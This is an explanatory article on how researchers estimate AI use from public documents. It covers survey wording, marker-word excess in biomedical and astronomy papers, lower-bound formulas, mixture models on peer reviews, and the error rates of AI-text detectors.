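# Estimating AI Use from Public Text, Code and Filings

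## What public traces of AI use are and why researchers look for them

People often publish what they write with AI, and the published version often contains evidence that they used it. Any such evidence in a public document is a *trace*. For example, a scientific abstract may contain an unusual number of words that chatbots use more than people do, or a change to a software project may include the name of the AI tool that produced it. Researchers outside the AI companies collect traces from scientific papers, peer reviews, web pages, code repositories, patents, company reports, court filings and government documents to estimate where people use AI, how much and for what. Nearly all of this work dates from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and gave the general public access to a large language model (a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text and code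 on request).

People who want to measure someone else's AI use often cannot see the systems that record it, so they look for traces in public material. A government may want to know how far a rival's ministries rely on AI, a journalist how much of a website a machine wrote, or an academic whether conference reviewers still write their own reviews. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) look for AI-written passages in documents from American and Chinese government bodies. They cite as a model the work of the economist Armen Alchian, who in 1954 used public share prices to work out that lithium was the fusion fuel in the new hydrogen bomb.

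### What the providers know

The companies that run AI models hold the fullest records of AI use. Their provider logs record what users asked for, which accounts they used, and how much text or code the models returned. The large providers already count queries and tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Brookings' *Counting AI*, a proposal for adding AI to the US national accounts, would have them pool those counts into an index by industry and region.

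Outsiders see only the usage data that AI companies choose to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published studies of their own users' conversations, but each study covers only one company's customers. Goldschlag warns in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that a firm can stop producing public statistics when doing so no longer benefits it. When someone downloads a model and runs it on a private machine, no provider has a log of its use. Even when a provider has a log, it ends with the model's reply, so the provider usually cannot tell whether the user published the text, rewrote it or threw it away.

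Trust is another reason to look for public traces. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which deals with measuring AI systems after their release, notes that the developer or operator often holds the most complete data and may also have an interest in the conclusion. Choosing which events to log and how to define them already shapes the evidence. Social media researchers have faced similar problems. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), those without access to platform data had to scrape public pages, Facebook sued one group that did so, and those who did receive data from a company had no independent way to check it. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for corporate carbon accounts, reports that even firms that rely on hosted chat or developer tools often have little or no information about their own token use.

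### What surveys and official statistics add

Surveys are the obvious alternative to public traces. A good survey covers every provider, along with the models that people run privately, and a statistical agency can draw a sample that represents a whole economy. The main American example is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends every two weeks to about 200,000 businesses out of a sample of 1.2 million. Its short history also shows how much survey results depend on the question asked.

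| Period of collection | What the Census Bureau asked about | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to autumn 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | from about 4% to about 10% |
| November 2025 to early October 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | from 17.3% to 24.6% |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", same functions | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The jump from 10% to 17% in November 2025 came from broader survey wording, not a rush to adopt AI. Goldschlag explains that the older wording left out firms that used AI only for tasks such as drafting marketing material, sorting accounts or brainstorming about new products. Economists had already suspected that the older question missed such uses. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compared the American figures with a European survey that lists eight AI technologies and asks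 about any business purpose. European firms were on average five times as likely to use AI for some purpose as to use it in production. Applying that pattern to the 7% of American firms that reported production use in early 2025 gives about 34% for any purpose. The reworded American question produced half that figure, perhaps partly because it asks about AI in general rather than listing specific technologies.

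The second rewording was made to comply with an executive order, not for measurement reasons. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the September 2026 order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (SI), and *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) traces the change through the survey's forms. The new form explains that SI was formerly called AI. In the two-week figures tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the national rate fell by 0.4 points at the change and then recovered. It had fallen further, by 1.4 points, between late January and early February 2026, when the wording stayed the same. The share of "do not know" answers was 10 to 11% in late 2025 and has since reached 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses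 Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), but nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

Estimates of AI use depend just as much on whom a survey asks. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) on the job, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These numbers can all be right. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of the workforce, and the largest firms adopt AI most, so counting firms gives a much lower figure than counting the people who work in them. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) instead uses payment records from Ramp, an expense-management company. More than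 half of the businesses in those records paid for an AI product in September 2026, about double the Census rate for the same weeks. However, Ramp's customers are not a cross-section of American business, and Goldschlag argues that the figure cannot represent the nation without reweighting.

Surveys have two further weaknesses that more careful wording won't fix. Respondents may not know that software they use every day contains AI, and official results can be slow to appear. The Census Bureau asked households about AI in June 2025 and released the answers in April 2026, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). The bureau's more detailed annual business survey runs about two years behind, while the two-week survey is quick but less detailed. A journal editor can't use any of these surveys to find out how many of last month's submissions a chatbot drafted.

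Public documents can sometimes provide evidence of AI use. Anyone can collect them, other researchers can repeat the count, and the evidence comes from what people did rather than what they told a survey. Researchers who develop a better method in 2026 can also apply it to papers from 2021, but they can't go back and add a better question to a 2021 survey of firms.

### Stylistic traces, explicit traces and declared use

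A *stylistic trace* is a statistical pattern in wording or code that is more common in AI output than in human work. The best-known example is the verb "delve", which became far more frequent in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT spread. A single use of "delve" doesn't show that AI wrote the text, since people used the word long before 2022. A rise in its frequency across thousands of documents is evidence of AI use in the collection as a whole, but much weaker evidence that any one author used AI.

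An *explicit trace* names the AI tool. Programmers save their work in steps called commits, each with a short message, and some AI coding tools add a line to that message listing the tool as co-author. The line is strong evidence that the tool took part in that commit, but a missing line is only weak evidence that no AI was used, because the programmer can switch the line off, delete it, or copy code from a chat window, which never adds one.

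*Declared use* is a statement by a person or organisation that they use AI. For example, Atkinson and O'Bryan's paper on AI writing in government documents ends with a notice that they used language models for data-collection scripts, figures and drafting prose. Declarations can include details that leave no other trace, such as what the tool was used for. They depend on candour and on the rules about who must declare. American agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but the requirement exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses, and government auditors have found inventories incomplete or inaccurate.

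### From use to estimate

Every estimate of AI use from public documents depends on the same five steps, and some use can be missed at each one. Someone uses AI, the use leaves a trace in a document, the document becomes public, a researcher includes it in a sample, and a method turns the traces in the sample into a number.

Some AI use is missed at the start because of how it is defined. A researcher has to decide whether a grammar correction, a translation or a search engine's automatic summary counts as AI use, and people who do not notice the AI in their software will not think of themselves as users.

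Much AI use leaves no public trace because it never produces a document. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that writing and technical help were the most common uses early on, but that practical guidance and information-seeking had overtaken them by 2025. The sample does not represent those countries' populations, but the shift matters because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tax rule publishes nothing. Even when there is a document, a careful writer may edit out the wording typical of AI.

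Most documents stay private. Outside researchers don't see emails, internal memos, closed code repositories or classified analyses, and they seldom see rejected manuscripts. Documents that do become public may appear late, so a paper published this month can reflect how its authors worked a year ago.

Sampling can also miss AI use. Atkinson and O'Bryan collected more than 3,000 documents from ten sources, but for 2026 they had only five from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They found no sign of AI writing from that office, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate amount. The detection method will also miss some traces and produce false positives.

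A little arithmetic shows which of these losses a researcher can repair. Let $U$ be the number of times people in some field use AI in a year. Let $t$ be the share of those uses that leave a trace in a document, $p$ the share of those documents that become public, $s$ the share of public documents in the sample, and $d$ the share of traces in the sample that the method picks up. If each use that leaves a trace yields one document, the number of true finds is

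$$N = U \times t \times p \times s \times d$$

and false alarms come on top. With invented values of 10,000 uses, $t = 0.3$, $p = 0.2$, $s = 0.5$ and $d = 0.9$, the researcher finds 270. The researcher chose the sample and so knows $s$, and can estimate $d$ by trying the method on documents of known origin. But $t$ and $p$ are usually unknown, and without them there is no way back from 270 to 10,000. They can also move by themselves. If a company changes its coding tool so that it names itself in every commit, and $t$ doubles to 0.6, the count doubles to 540 although nobody uses AI any more than before. For this reason most careful studies do not try to estimate total use at all. They estimate the share of AI-assisted work within a defined collection of public documents, called a *corpus*, and leave the step from there to the wider world as a separate argument.

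### Four quantities under one name

"How much AI is there in these documents?" can mean at least two things. One is the share of documents that AI touched. The other is the share of the text that AI wrote. Both go by the name *prevalence*, and they can lie far apart. Imagine a corpus of ten reports, each 1,000 words long:

| Number of reports | AI-written words in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 100 |
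| 5 | 0 |

Researchers can correctly report three different shares of AI use for the same ten reports. AI was used in five of them, so the share of documents is 50%. It wrote 1,400 of the 10,000 words, so the share of text is 14%. It wrote most of only one report, so a researcher who counts only such reports gets 10%.

The estimate also depends on whether longer documents count for more. Suppose the report that AI wrote in full ran to 11,000 words while the others stayed as they were. AI would then have written 11,400 of the corpus's 20,000 words, or 57%. Averaging the AI shares of the ten reports would still give 14%, because the long report counts no more than a short one. Atkinson and O'Bryan use this second method. Their 2026 figures, 7% for the Chinese sources and 5% for the American ones, are averages of the share of each document that a program flagged as AI-generated. The 5% does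 not mean that AI wrote one American document in twenty, since a little AI text in many documents would give the same average as a few documents written entirely by AI.

Documents are a poor guide to the share of *people* using AI, because one prolific author can account for all five of the AI-assisted reports. Surveys measure it better. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half do in only 40% of occupations.

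The number of users also doesn't show the *volume* of use. Allen cites figures for November 2025 in which 40.7% of American workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, while the executives averaged an hour and a half of use a week. Volume is what provider logs measure best, but it is the hardest quantity to measure from public documents, because a finished page looks the same whether it took one prompt or two hundred.

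### Detectors, their errors and the baseline

Many studies of stylistic traces rely on a *detector*, a program that scores a text for signs of AI authorship. Pangram, the commercial detector used in Atkinson and O'Bryan's study, splits a document into sections, classifies each, and returns the fraction it labels AI-generated.

Two numbers describe how often a detector is right. *Sensitivity* is the share of AI-written documents that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of human-written documents that it does not flag. If a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% checks 1,000 documents, 200 of them written by AI, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 8. The raw estimate is 18.8%, close to the true 20%. If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000, the detector correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags about 10. The raw estimate is then 1.9%, nearly twice the true 1%, and more than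 half of the flagged documents are human-written. A small loss of specificity therefore distorts the estimate most where AI use is rare. Researchers who know both numbers can correct the total with a short formula, but no formula can identify which flagged documents are mistakes.

To measure a detector's specificity, researchers need documents that people certainly wrote. Hardly anyone had a chatbot to write with before ChatGPT's release, so almost anything a detector flags in a document from 2021 is a false alarm. In Atkinson and O'Bryan's 864 documents from that year, the flagged share was close to zero in all ten sources. Sensitivity is harder to measure because researchers usually have to generate the AI texts for the test themselves, and those may be easier to detect than the edited, half-rewritten passages that people publish.

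A signal's *baseline* is its level before November 2022. The baseline exposes false alarms and lets researchers project what human writing alone would look like today. If a word appeared in 1 abstract in 1,000 for years and now appears in 10, the extra 9 need explaining. The projection assumes that human writing would have carried on much as before. That assumption was fairly safe in 2023, but it becomes less safe every year as subjects and fashions change and people pick up phrases from AI text. Researchers can't check it by collecting new writing from a world without chatbots.

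## Counting the words that AI overuses in scientific papers

Scientific papers suit the comparison with a baseline because databases hold millions of them with publication dates, and they follow a fairly fixed pattern. Researchers look for *marker words*, which models overuse and whose frequency rose sharply after chatbots spread. They estimate how many papers would contain those words if the trend from before ChatGPT had continued, and attribute the excess to AI. The idea comes from epidemiology, where researchers estimated the toll of COVID-19 by comparing deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

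### Choosing the words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, developed the method on 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. ("LLM" stands for large language model.) For each word and each year from 2010 to 2024, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained the word at least once. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and measured how far the actual share exceeded this projection. If a word had been declining, they held the projection at its 2022 level, which made the measured excess smaller.

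They measured the excess both as a ratio and as a difference in percentage points, because a ratio alone can make a rare word look more widespread than it is. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, but it had been so rare that the increase amounted to few abstracts. "Potential" was already common, so a modest relative increase put its share of abstracts 5.2 percentage points above the projection, which amounts to many more abstracts than the increase in "delves".

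Word frequencies also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers found that 190 words passed their thresholds for unusual growth in 2021, almost all of them about the pandemic. In 2024 the number was 454, and most of these words could appear in a paper on any subject. The researchers sorted the words by hand into content words and style words, without seeing which year each came from, and discarded the content words. That left 379 style words for 2024, two thirds of them verbs. Later studies of biomedical papers have reused this list.

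### From extra words to a share of papers

The difference between the observed and expected share of abstracts containing a word gives a minimum for AI use. If the share containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than the trend predicts, and AI caused the whole excess, then AI must have written or edited at least 5.2% of abstracts. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) derive a higher minimum from the same data in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*.

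Let $b$ be the share of papers written with AI help. Let $q$ be the share of all papers that contain a marker word, $p_{human}$ the share that would contain it if nobody used AI, and $p_{AI}$ the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it. The observed share is then a weighted average:

$$q = (1-b)\,p_{human} + b\,p_{AI}$$

Solving for $b$ gives

$$b = \frac{q - p_{human}}{p_{AI} - p_{human}}$$

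Researchers can count $q$ and project $p_{human}$ from the years before ChatGPT, here by fitting a straight line to 2018–2022. They can't observe $p_{AI}$, because they don't know which papers had AI help. But no share can exceed 1. Setting $p_{AI}$ to 1 makes the denominator as large as possible and the result as small as possible, so

$$b \geq \frac{q - p_{human}}{1 - p_{human}}$$

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of the biomedical abstracts that Holzwarth and colleagues studied, compared with an expected 33%. The formula divides this 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word, which gives 25%, so at least a quarter of the abstracts had AI help. The result is higher than 17% because about a third of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway and so don't add to the excess.

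The true share could be much higher than 25%. If, say, only 60% of AI-assisted abstracts contained "these", the exact formula would give 0.17 / 0.27, or 63%. An estimate based on a single word has such a wide range because models don't use any one word every time.

### Pooling words until the bound is nearly tight

Holzwarth and colleagues narrow the range by counting papers that contain at least one word from a large set. A paper drafted with AI may not contain "these", but it probably contains at least one of a few hundred words that models overuse. As the set grows, $p_{AI}$ gets closer to 1 and the minimum gets closer to the true share.

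The set has to include some common words. The 200 rarest markers together gave a minimum of only 11% for abstracts in December 2025, less than "these" gives alone. But if the set includes too many common words, nearly every human-written paper contains at least one of them. Then $1 - p_{human}$ is close to zero, and dividing by it turns a tiny error in the projection into a large error in the estimate.

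To find a balance, the researchers ordered the words from rare to common and tried 19 cut-offs. They calculated the minimum on the 2025 papers for each resulting set of words, threw out sets with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and kept the set with the highest minimum. With that set, nearly all papers usually contained at least one of the words, so nearly all AI-assisted papers must have too. The researchers therefore treat the result as an estimate of the AI-assisted share rather than just a minimum.

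They checked the procedure on simulated data, with 100,000 documents a year and 500 marker words. Each word was 1.5 to 6 times as common in AI-assisted documents as in human ones. The procedure estimated the share of AI-assisted documents to within 2 percentage points at every share they tested, from none to all.

This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but the simulation was an easier test than real papers in two ways. The researchers took the human word frequencies directly from simulated documents without AI, so they didn't have to project a trend. Every AI-assisted document also had the same raised chance of containing each word, independently of the others. Real AI help ranges from fixing a few commas to writing the whole paper, and the lightest help may add no marker words.

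An experiment with Korean abstracts suggests that word counts often miss light editing. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) asked two OpenAI models to polish 100 real abstracts from 2019 without changing their content. The share of abstracts containing the Korean verb for "suggest", one of the strongest markers in recent Korean papers, rose from 9% to 10% with one model and 11% with the other. When one of those models instead wrote abstracts of normal length from just a title, 27% contained the verb. If English behaves similarly, the pooled estimate misses some authors who only used a model to tidy their prose.

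### Results for 1.19 million biomedical papers

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to PubMed Central, the US National Institutes of Health's free archive of full-text papers. They kept 1,194,287 English papers from 2017 to 2025 that had an introduction, methods, results and discussion. With those four sections combined, the estimated share of papers with AI help was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, and had reached 89% by December 2025. 王 (2026) reports in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* that Kobak at first thought the team had made a mistake and accepted the numbers only after repeated checks.

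The 89% is a share of documents. A paper counts if AI helped with any part of it, even one paragraph, so longer texts are more likely to count. To compare sections fairly, the researchers also took a random 255-word passage from each, about the length of an abstract.

| Part of the paper, December 2025 | Whole part | 255-word sample |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
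| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| All four sections joined | 89% | 40% |

The last row is the most useful for understanding the headline number. Nine in ten papers had some AI help, but only 40% of passages did. The 40% is not the share of words that AI wrote, because a passage counts even if a model only rephrased one sentence.

AI help also seems to cluster in particular papers. The median paper in the archive has about 5,200 words, or roughly twenty passages of this length. If each passage independently had a 40% chance of AI help, practically every paper would contain some, but about a tenth apparently contain none.

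Authors use AI more where they argue and interpret than where they describe procedures. Discussion samples were about twice as likely as methods samples to have AI help (68% versus 32%). The figure for whole methods sections was higher, at 54%, so many authors probably used AI on only parts of the section.

### Differences between countries

The estimates for all of 2025 differ greatly by the country of the first author. South Korea had the highest, at 0.85 with a standard error of 0.02, followed by China at 0.82 and Taiwan at 0.80. The United Kingdom had the lowest, at 0.28 with a standard error of 0.07. The combined estimate was 0.37 for countries where most people speak English as a first language and 0.72 for the rest of the world.

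Translation and language editing are an obvious reason for such a gap. But Kobak and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in 2024 abstracts, point out that native English speakers may be better at noticing and removing the words that models overuse. In that case, the measured gap would be larger than the actual difference in AI use.

The British figure is also much less certain than the Korean one. For these comparisons, Holzwarth and colleagues used one fixed set of 251 marker words. In 2022, 91% of British papers already contained at least one of these words, against 72% of South Korean papers, so the British share had little room to rise. The published numbers imply that the expected British share in 2025 was about 93% and the observed share was 95%. Lowering the expected share by one point would raise the British estimate from 28% to about 37%, and raising it by one point would cut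 the estimate to about 16%. The same one-point error would move the South Korean estimate by less than one point.

France (0.33) and Australia (0.31) have standard errors of 0.11, so the order at the bottom of the list is unreliable. The gap between East Asian and English-speaking countries is far too wide for sampling error to explain. The fixed word set makes some country figures too low. It gives 0.68 for the whole archive in 2025, while the set chosen for full papers gives 0.77.

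### How far to trust the projection

The standard errors cover the normal scatter of past years around the trend line, but not a change in the trend itself after 2022.

One check is to pretend that ChatGPT came out earlier than it did. Lee fitted trends to Korean abstracts from the years before ChatGPT, projected them one to four years ahead, and looked for an excess in years when there should have been none. For pooled sets of words, the false excess never exceeded 2.9 percentage points. A straight line therefore works fairly well over a few years, at least when the excess is measured as the difference between observed and expected shares.

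However, the newer formula divides that difference by $1 - p_{human}$, which can greatly magnify a small error. Saad and Ting (2026) found an example in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*. They ran Holzwarth and colleagues' method on the full text of astronomy papers, and 38 marker words gave an AI share of 47% for 2025. Ten ordinary astronomy words that there is no reason to expect models to overuse, such as "galaxy" and "temperature", gave 51%, when the result should have been close to zero.

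Saad and Ting blame the length of the documents. The method counts documents that contain a word at least once, and a full astronomy paper is about thirty times as long as an abstract. If the trend predicts that 98% of papers will contain at least one of the ten words, and the actual share is 99% because papers have become slightly longer, the formula gives 0.01 / 0.02. Half of all papers would then appear to have had AI help.

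This is the most serious problem for the 89% figure, which also comes from full papers. Holzwarth and colleagues reject word sets with large standard errors, which removes some of the worst cases, but they don't report a test with neutral words. Such a test would be more useful than another simulation. The results for 255-word samples are more reliable because increases in paper length can't affect them. They indicate that AI helped write about two thirds of abstracts and of discussion passages in December 2025, which would be a very high rate even if the full-paper figure is somewhat inflated.

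Saad and Ting's own estimate of AI use is also high, at 54% of astronomy papers for 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026. They count marker words relative to each paper's length and calibrate the counts on 392 papers whose authors say they used a language model. This estimate also depends on the projection. They get 54% by assuming that the slow rise of these words before 2020 continued, and other assumptions about human writing raise it by up to 26 points.

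### The choice of word sets

Taking the highest of many minimums can also introduce error, because each contains some noise and the highest is more likely than the others to be high by luck. The limit on standard errors keeps this effect small, and Holzwarth and colleagues chose the set once, on 2025 data, and applied it to the other years.

Lee guards against lucky selection more thoroughly by choosing the words on one half of the journals and measuring them on the other half. With this precaution, the plain difference implies that at least 20.6% of Korean abstracts had AI help in 2025 and at least 33.0% in January to August 2026. Holzwarth and colleagues' newer method gives 41.9% and 72.1% with the same precaution, so lucky selection can't be the main reason its numbers are so high.

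Some of the words may reflect what researchers study rather than how they write. Lee had three language models classify the Korean markers independently. When Lee kept only the words that all three classified as stylistic, the minimum for 2026 fell from 33.0% to 14.7%. But when Lee compared each 2026 abstract with the most similar older abstract from the same journal, the excess was 34.1 points, so a change of subject doesn't seem to explain much of it. The strict classification may have excluded many real markers.

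Word lists also go out of date. "Delve" peaked in astronomy papers in 2024 and has since fallen towards its old level, while "underscore" was still rising in 2026. Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted astronomy papers used marker words at 3.5 times the human rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times in 2026. New models may be part of the reason. In Lee's tests, an OpenAI model from 2024 used the Korean verb for "contribute" in 77% of the abstracts it wrote, while two of the company's 2026 models used it in 5% and 6%. Holzwarth and colleagues took their words from 2024 abstracts, and almost all were still above their old levels in 2025. Extending their series to papers from late 2026 would probably need a new list, because a decline in the old words could be mistaken for a decline in AI use.

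### Why earlier estimates were lower

Published estimates for the same year differ by a factor of four or more, mostly because they measure different things.

| Study | Texts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | Full papers, all fields | 1.2–1.6% | 12% | |
| Kobak and colleagues | PubMed abstracts | | at least 13.5% | |
| Siler | Full papers, four publishers | 12% | 36% | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | PubMed Central abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% |
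| Holzwarth and colleagues | PubMed Central full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% |

In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) aimed for a cautious estimate that anyone could repeat by searching Dimensions, a database that covers every field of research. For each group of words, Gray took the fastest growth in any single year up to 2022 and assumed that, without LLMs, use would have kept growing at that rate. The number of 2024 papers containing at least two of eight marker words exceeded this baseline by about 730,000, or 12% of the year's output. The 1.2–1.6% estimate for 2023 came from an earlier study by Gray that used a similar method.

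Gray also searched for "red", "blue" and "yellow" as a control and found a surplus of just 0.6%. This is reassuring about the database, but the control barely tests for the problem that Saad and Ting found, because only about a quarter of papers contain one of the colour words, far below the range in which small errors grow.

Gray's 12% is low mainly because many AI-assisted papers don't contain two of the eight words. Based on the published counts, about 14% of papers were expected to contain two of them, and 26% did. With those numbers, the newer formula raises the minimum only from 12% to 14%. The rest of the difference from Holzwarth and colleagues' 52% must come from the generous baseline, the small number of words and the inclusion of fields such as history and law, where Gray found much less growth.

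Kobak and colleagues' 13.5% for 2024 is low for similar reasons. It is the average of two plain differences, one from 291 rare words and the other from ten common ones, and the researchers presented it as a lower bound. The pooled method gives 31% for abstracts from the same year, although in a somewhat different collection of papers. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a mixture model and estimated 23% for computer-science abstracts in September 2024.

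Siler's *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026, PNAS) comes closest to the new estimates. It covers 7.3 million full papers from Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS, and scores each by how often it uses 228 marker words relative to its length. The share with signs of AI influence rose from 12% in 2023 to 57% in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues argue that this is still too low. Siler compares the distribution of scores before and after 2022, and in effect counts only the part of the later distribution that doesn't overlap with the earlier one. Some people have always used words like "comprehensive" and "crucial" often, and some AI-assisted papers rarely use them, so an AI-assisted paper can score the same as a human-written one and not be counted.

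That criticism is sound, but it doesn't show that 77% is the right figure for the papers Siler studied. Those four publishers cover many subjects outside biomedicine, and Siler found large differences between fields. Scoring papers by how often they use the words, relative to length, also avoids the problem with long documents. Running both methods on the same papers, with a set of neutral words as a control, would show how much of the 20-point gap comes from differences between the papers and how much from differences between the methods.

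## Estimating the AI share of a corpus as a mixture of two kinds of text

Counting marker words in a corpus doesn't show how often AI-assisted texts contain them. The bounds on biomedical papers come from assuming the highest possible value. Other researchers try to measure it by having a language model write texts like the ones they are studying. They count the words in both sets of texts and work out which blend of human and AI writing best explains the corpus. Statisticians call such a description of the corpus a *mixture model*.

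### How the method works

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* using peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. They collected about 40,000 reviews that people wrote for the 2018 to 2022 editions of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, before ChatGPT existed. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the text of papers and reviewing instructions, and had it write reviews.

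For each adjective $t$, they calculated the share $p(t)$ of human sentences that contain it and the share $q(t)$ of AI sentences that do. They used only adjectives because other kinds of word gave less stable results, and they left out technical terms. The probability that a person would write a sentence $x$, judged by its adjectives alone, is then

$$P(x) = \prod_{t \in x} p(t) \prod_{t \notin x} \bigl(1 - p(t)\bigr)$$

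The first product covers the adjectives in the sentence, and the second covers all the other adjectives. Replacing $p$ with $q$ gives $Q(x)$, the probability that the model would write the sentence. The formula assumes that each word occurs independently of the rest, which isn't true of real sentences, so the method's accuracy has to be tested.

If AI wrote a share $a$ of the sentences, the probability of a sentence picked at random is $(1-a)P(x) + aQ(x)$. Multiplying these probabilities over all $n$ sentences gives the probability of the whole corpus, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

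$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\bigl[(1-a)\,P(x_i) + a\,Q(x_i)\bigr]$$

The estimate is the value of $a$ that makes this sum largest. It is a share of text, not of documents.

### An example with two words

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, with invented frequencies. "Notable" appears in 10% of human sentences and 50% of AI sentences, and "unclear" in 40% of human sentences and 20% of AI sentences. There are four kinds of sentence:

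| Sentence contains | $P$ (human) | $Q$ (AI) | Number in a corpus of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "notable" only | 0.06 | 0.40 | 128 |
| "unclear" only | 0.36 | 0.10 | 308 |
| both | 0.04 | 0.10 | 52 |
| neither | 0.54 | 0.40 | 512 |

The log-likelihood is −1157.7 if AI wrote none of the sentences, −1129.5 if it wrote 10% of them, −1122.3 at 20% and −1127.9 at 30%. The best estimate is 20%, which matches the true share, since the counts in the last column come from 800 human and 200 AI sentences.

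The same table shows why an estimate of the total can be accurate even when judgments about single texts are not. The most suspicious sentences are the 128 that contain "notable" but not "unclear". AI wrote 80 of these and people wrote 48, so labeling all 128 as AI would be wrong three times in eight. It would also miss 120 of the 200 AI sentences, most of which contain neither word. The mixture model doesn't classify individual sentences. It uses only the four counts, and random variation in those matters less as the corpus grows. With 1,000 sentences, chance would typically move this estimate by about 3 percentage points, and with 100,000 by about 0.3.

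Liang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sentences, but only if $P$ and $Q$ are exactly right, so a larger corpus does not correct for a poor sample of AI text.

They also tried classifying each sentence separately and counting those flagged as AI, using blends of old human reviews and new AI ones. One detector, RADAR, flagged 99% of sentences whether the true AI share was zero or 25%. Another, Deepfake Text Detect, flagged at most 0.3%. The best alternative to their own method, a classifier they trained on the same reviews, estimated 18.8% when the true share was 25%. These detectors dated from 2023 or earlier, and a single sentence gives a detector little evidence, so the result doesn't settle how well current detectors do on whole documents.

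Such verdicts also misjudge some writers more often than others. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026), a dissertation that collects this line of work, describes a test in which seven widely used detectors misjudged more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. A corpus-level method can measure its false alarms on earlier texts from the same source. This measurement accounts for non-native writers too, as long as their share of the corpus stays about the same.

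### Tests on blends of known proportion

Liang and colleagues tested the method by mixing known amounts of GPT-4 text with reviews for ICLR 2023, which reviewers finished before ChatGPT's release. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the test on consumers' complaints about financial companies.

| True AI share of the text | Estimate, ICLR 2023 reviews | Estimate, consumer complaints |
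|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 26.5% |

The errors are small relative to a share of 20% but large relative to one of 2.5%. In the complaints, the method estimates a true share of 2.5% as 4.6%, which is 2.1 points too high. The errors are also much larger than the published margins of error, which is only 0.2 points either way for the 4.6% estimate. These margins cover only sampling error, so an estimate could be off by another two or three points, and one below about 3% may mean no AI use at all.

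Light editing barely changes the estimate. When the researchers had ChatGPT correct the grammar of old ICLR reviews, the estimate rose only from 1.5% to 2.2%. They also had a model condense reviews to an outline and write them out again. When this text made up 25% of the corpus, the method estimated 22.7%. The estimates therefore measure text that a model wrote or substantially rewrote, including text that it wrote from someone's notes.

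### First results: reviews and papers

The first estimates put the AI share of the text in reviews submitted in 2023 at 6.5% for CoRL (a robotics conference), 9.1% for NeurIPS (machine learning), 10.6% for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% for EMNLP (language processing). The same method gave about 2% for reviews written before ChatGPT's release, and showed no clear increase in reviews for Nature group journals. Studies of reviews at the 2026 conferences are a better guide to current practice.

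The exact estimates depended on which words the researchers counted. Counting adverbs, verbs or nouns instead of adjectives gave 9.1% to 13.5% for ICLR 2024 and 11.7% to 25.5% for EMNLP.

Comparisons within one conference can be useful even if the estimated AI shares aren't exact. At ICLR 2024, the AI share was 11.3% in reviews from the last three days before the deadline and 8.8% in earlier ones. It was 13.3% among reviewers who never replied to the authors and 3.6% among those who replied at least four times. Reviewers may have used ChatGPT because they were in a hurry, or less committed reviewers may have both used it more and replied less. The data can't separate these explanations.

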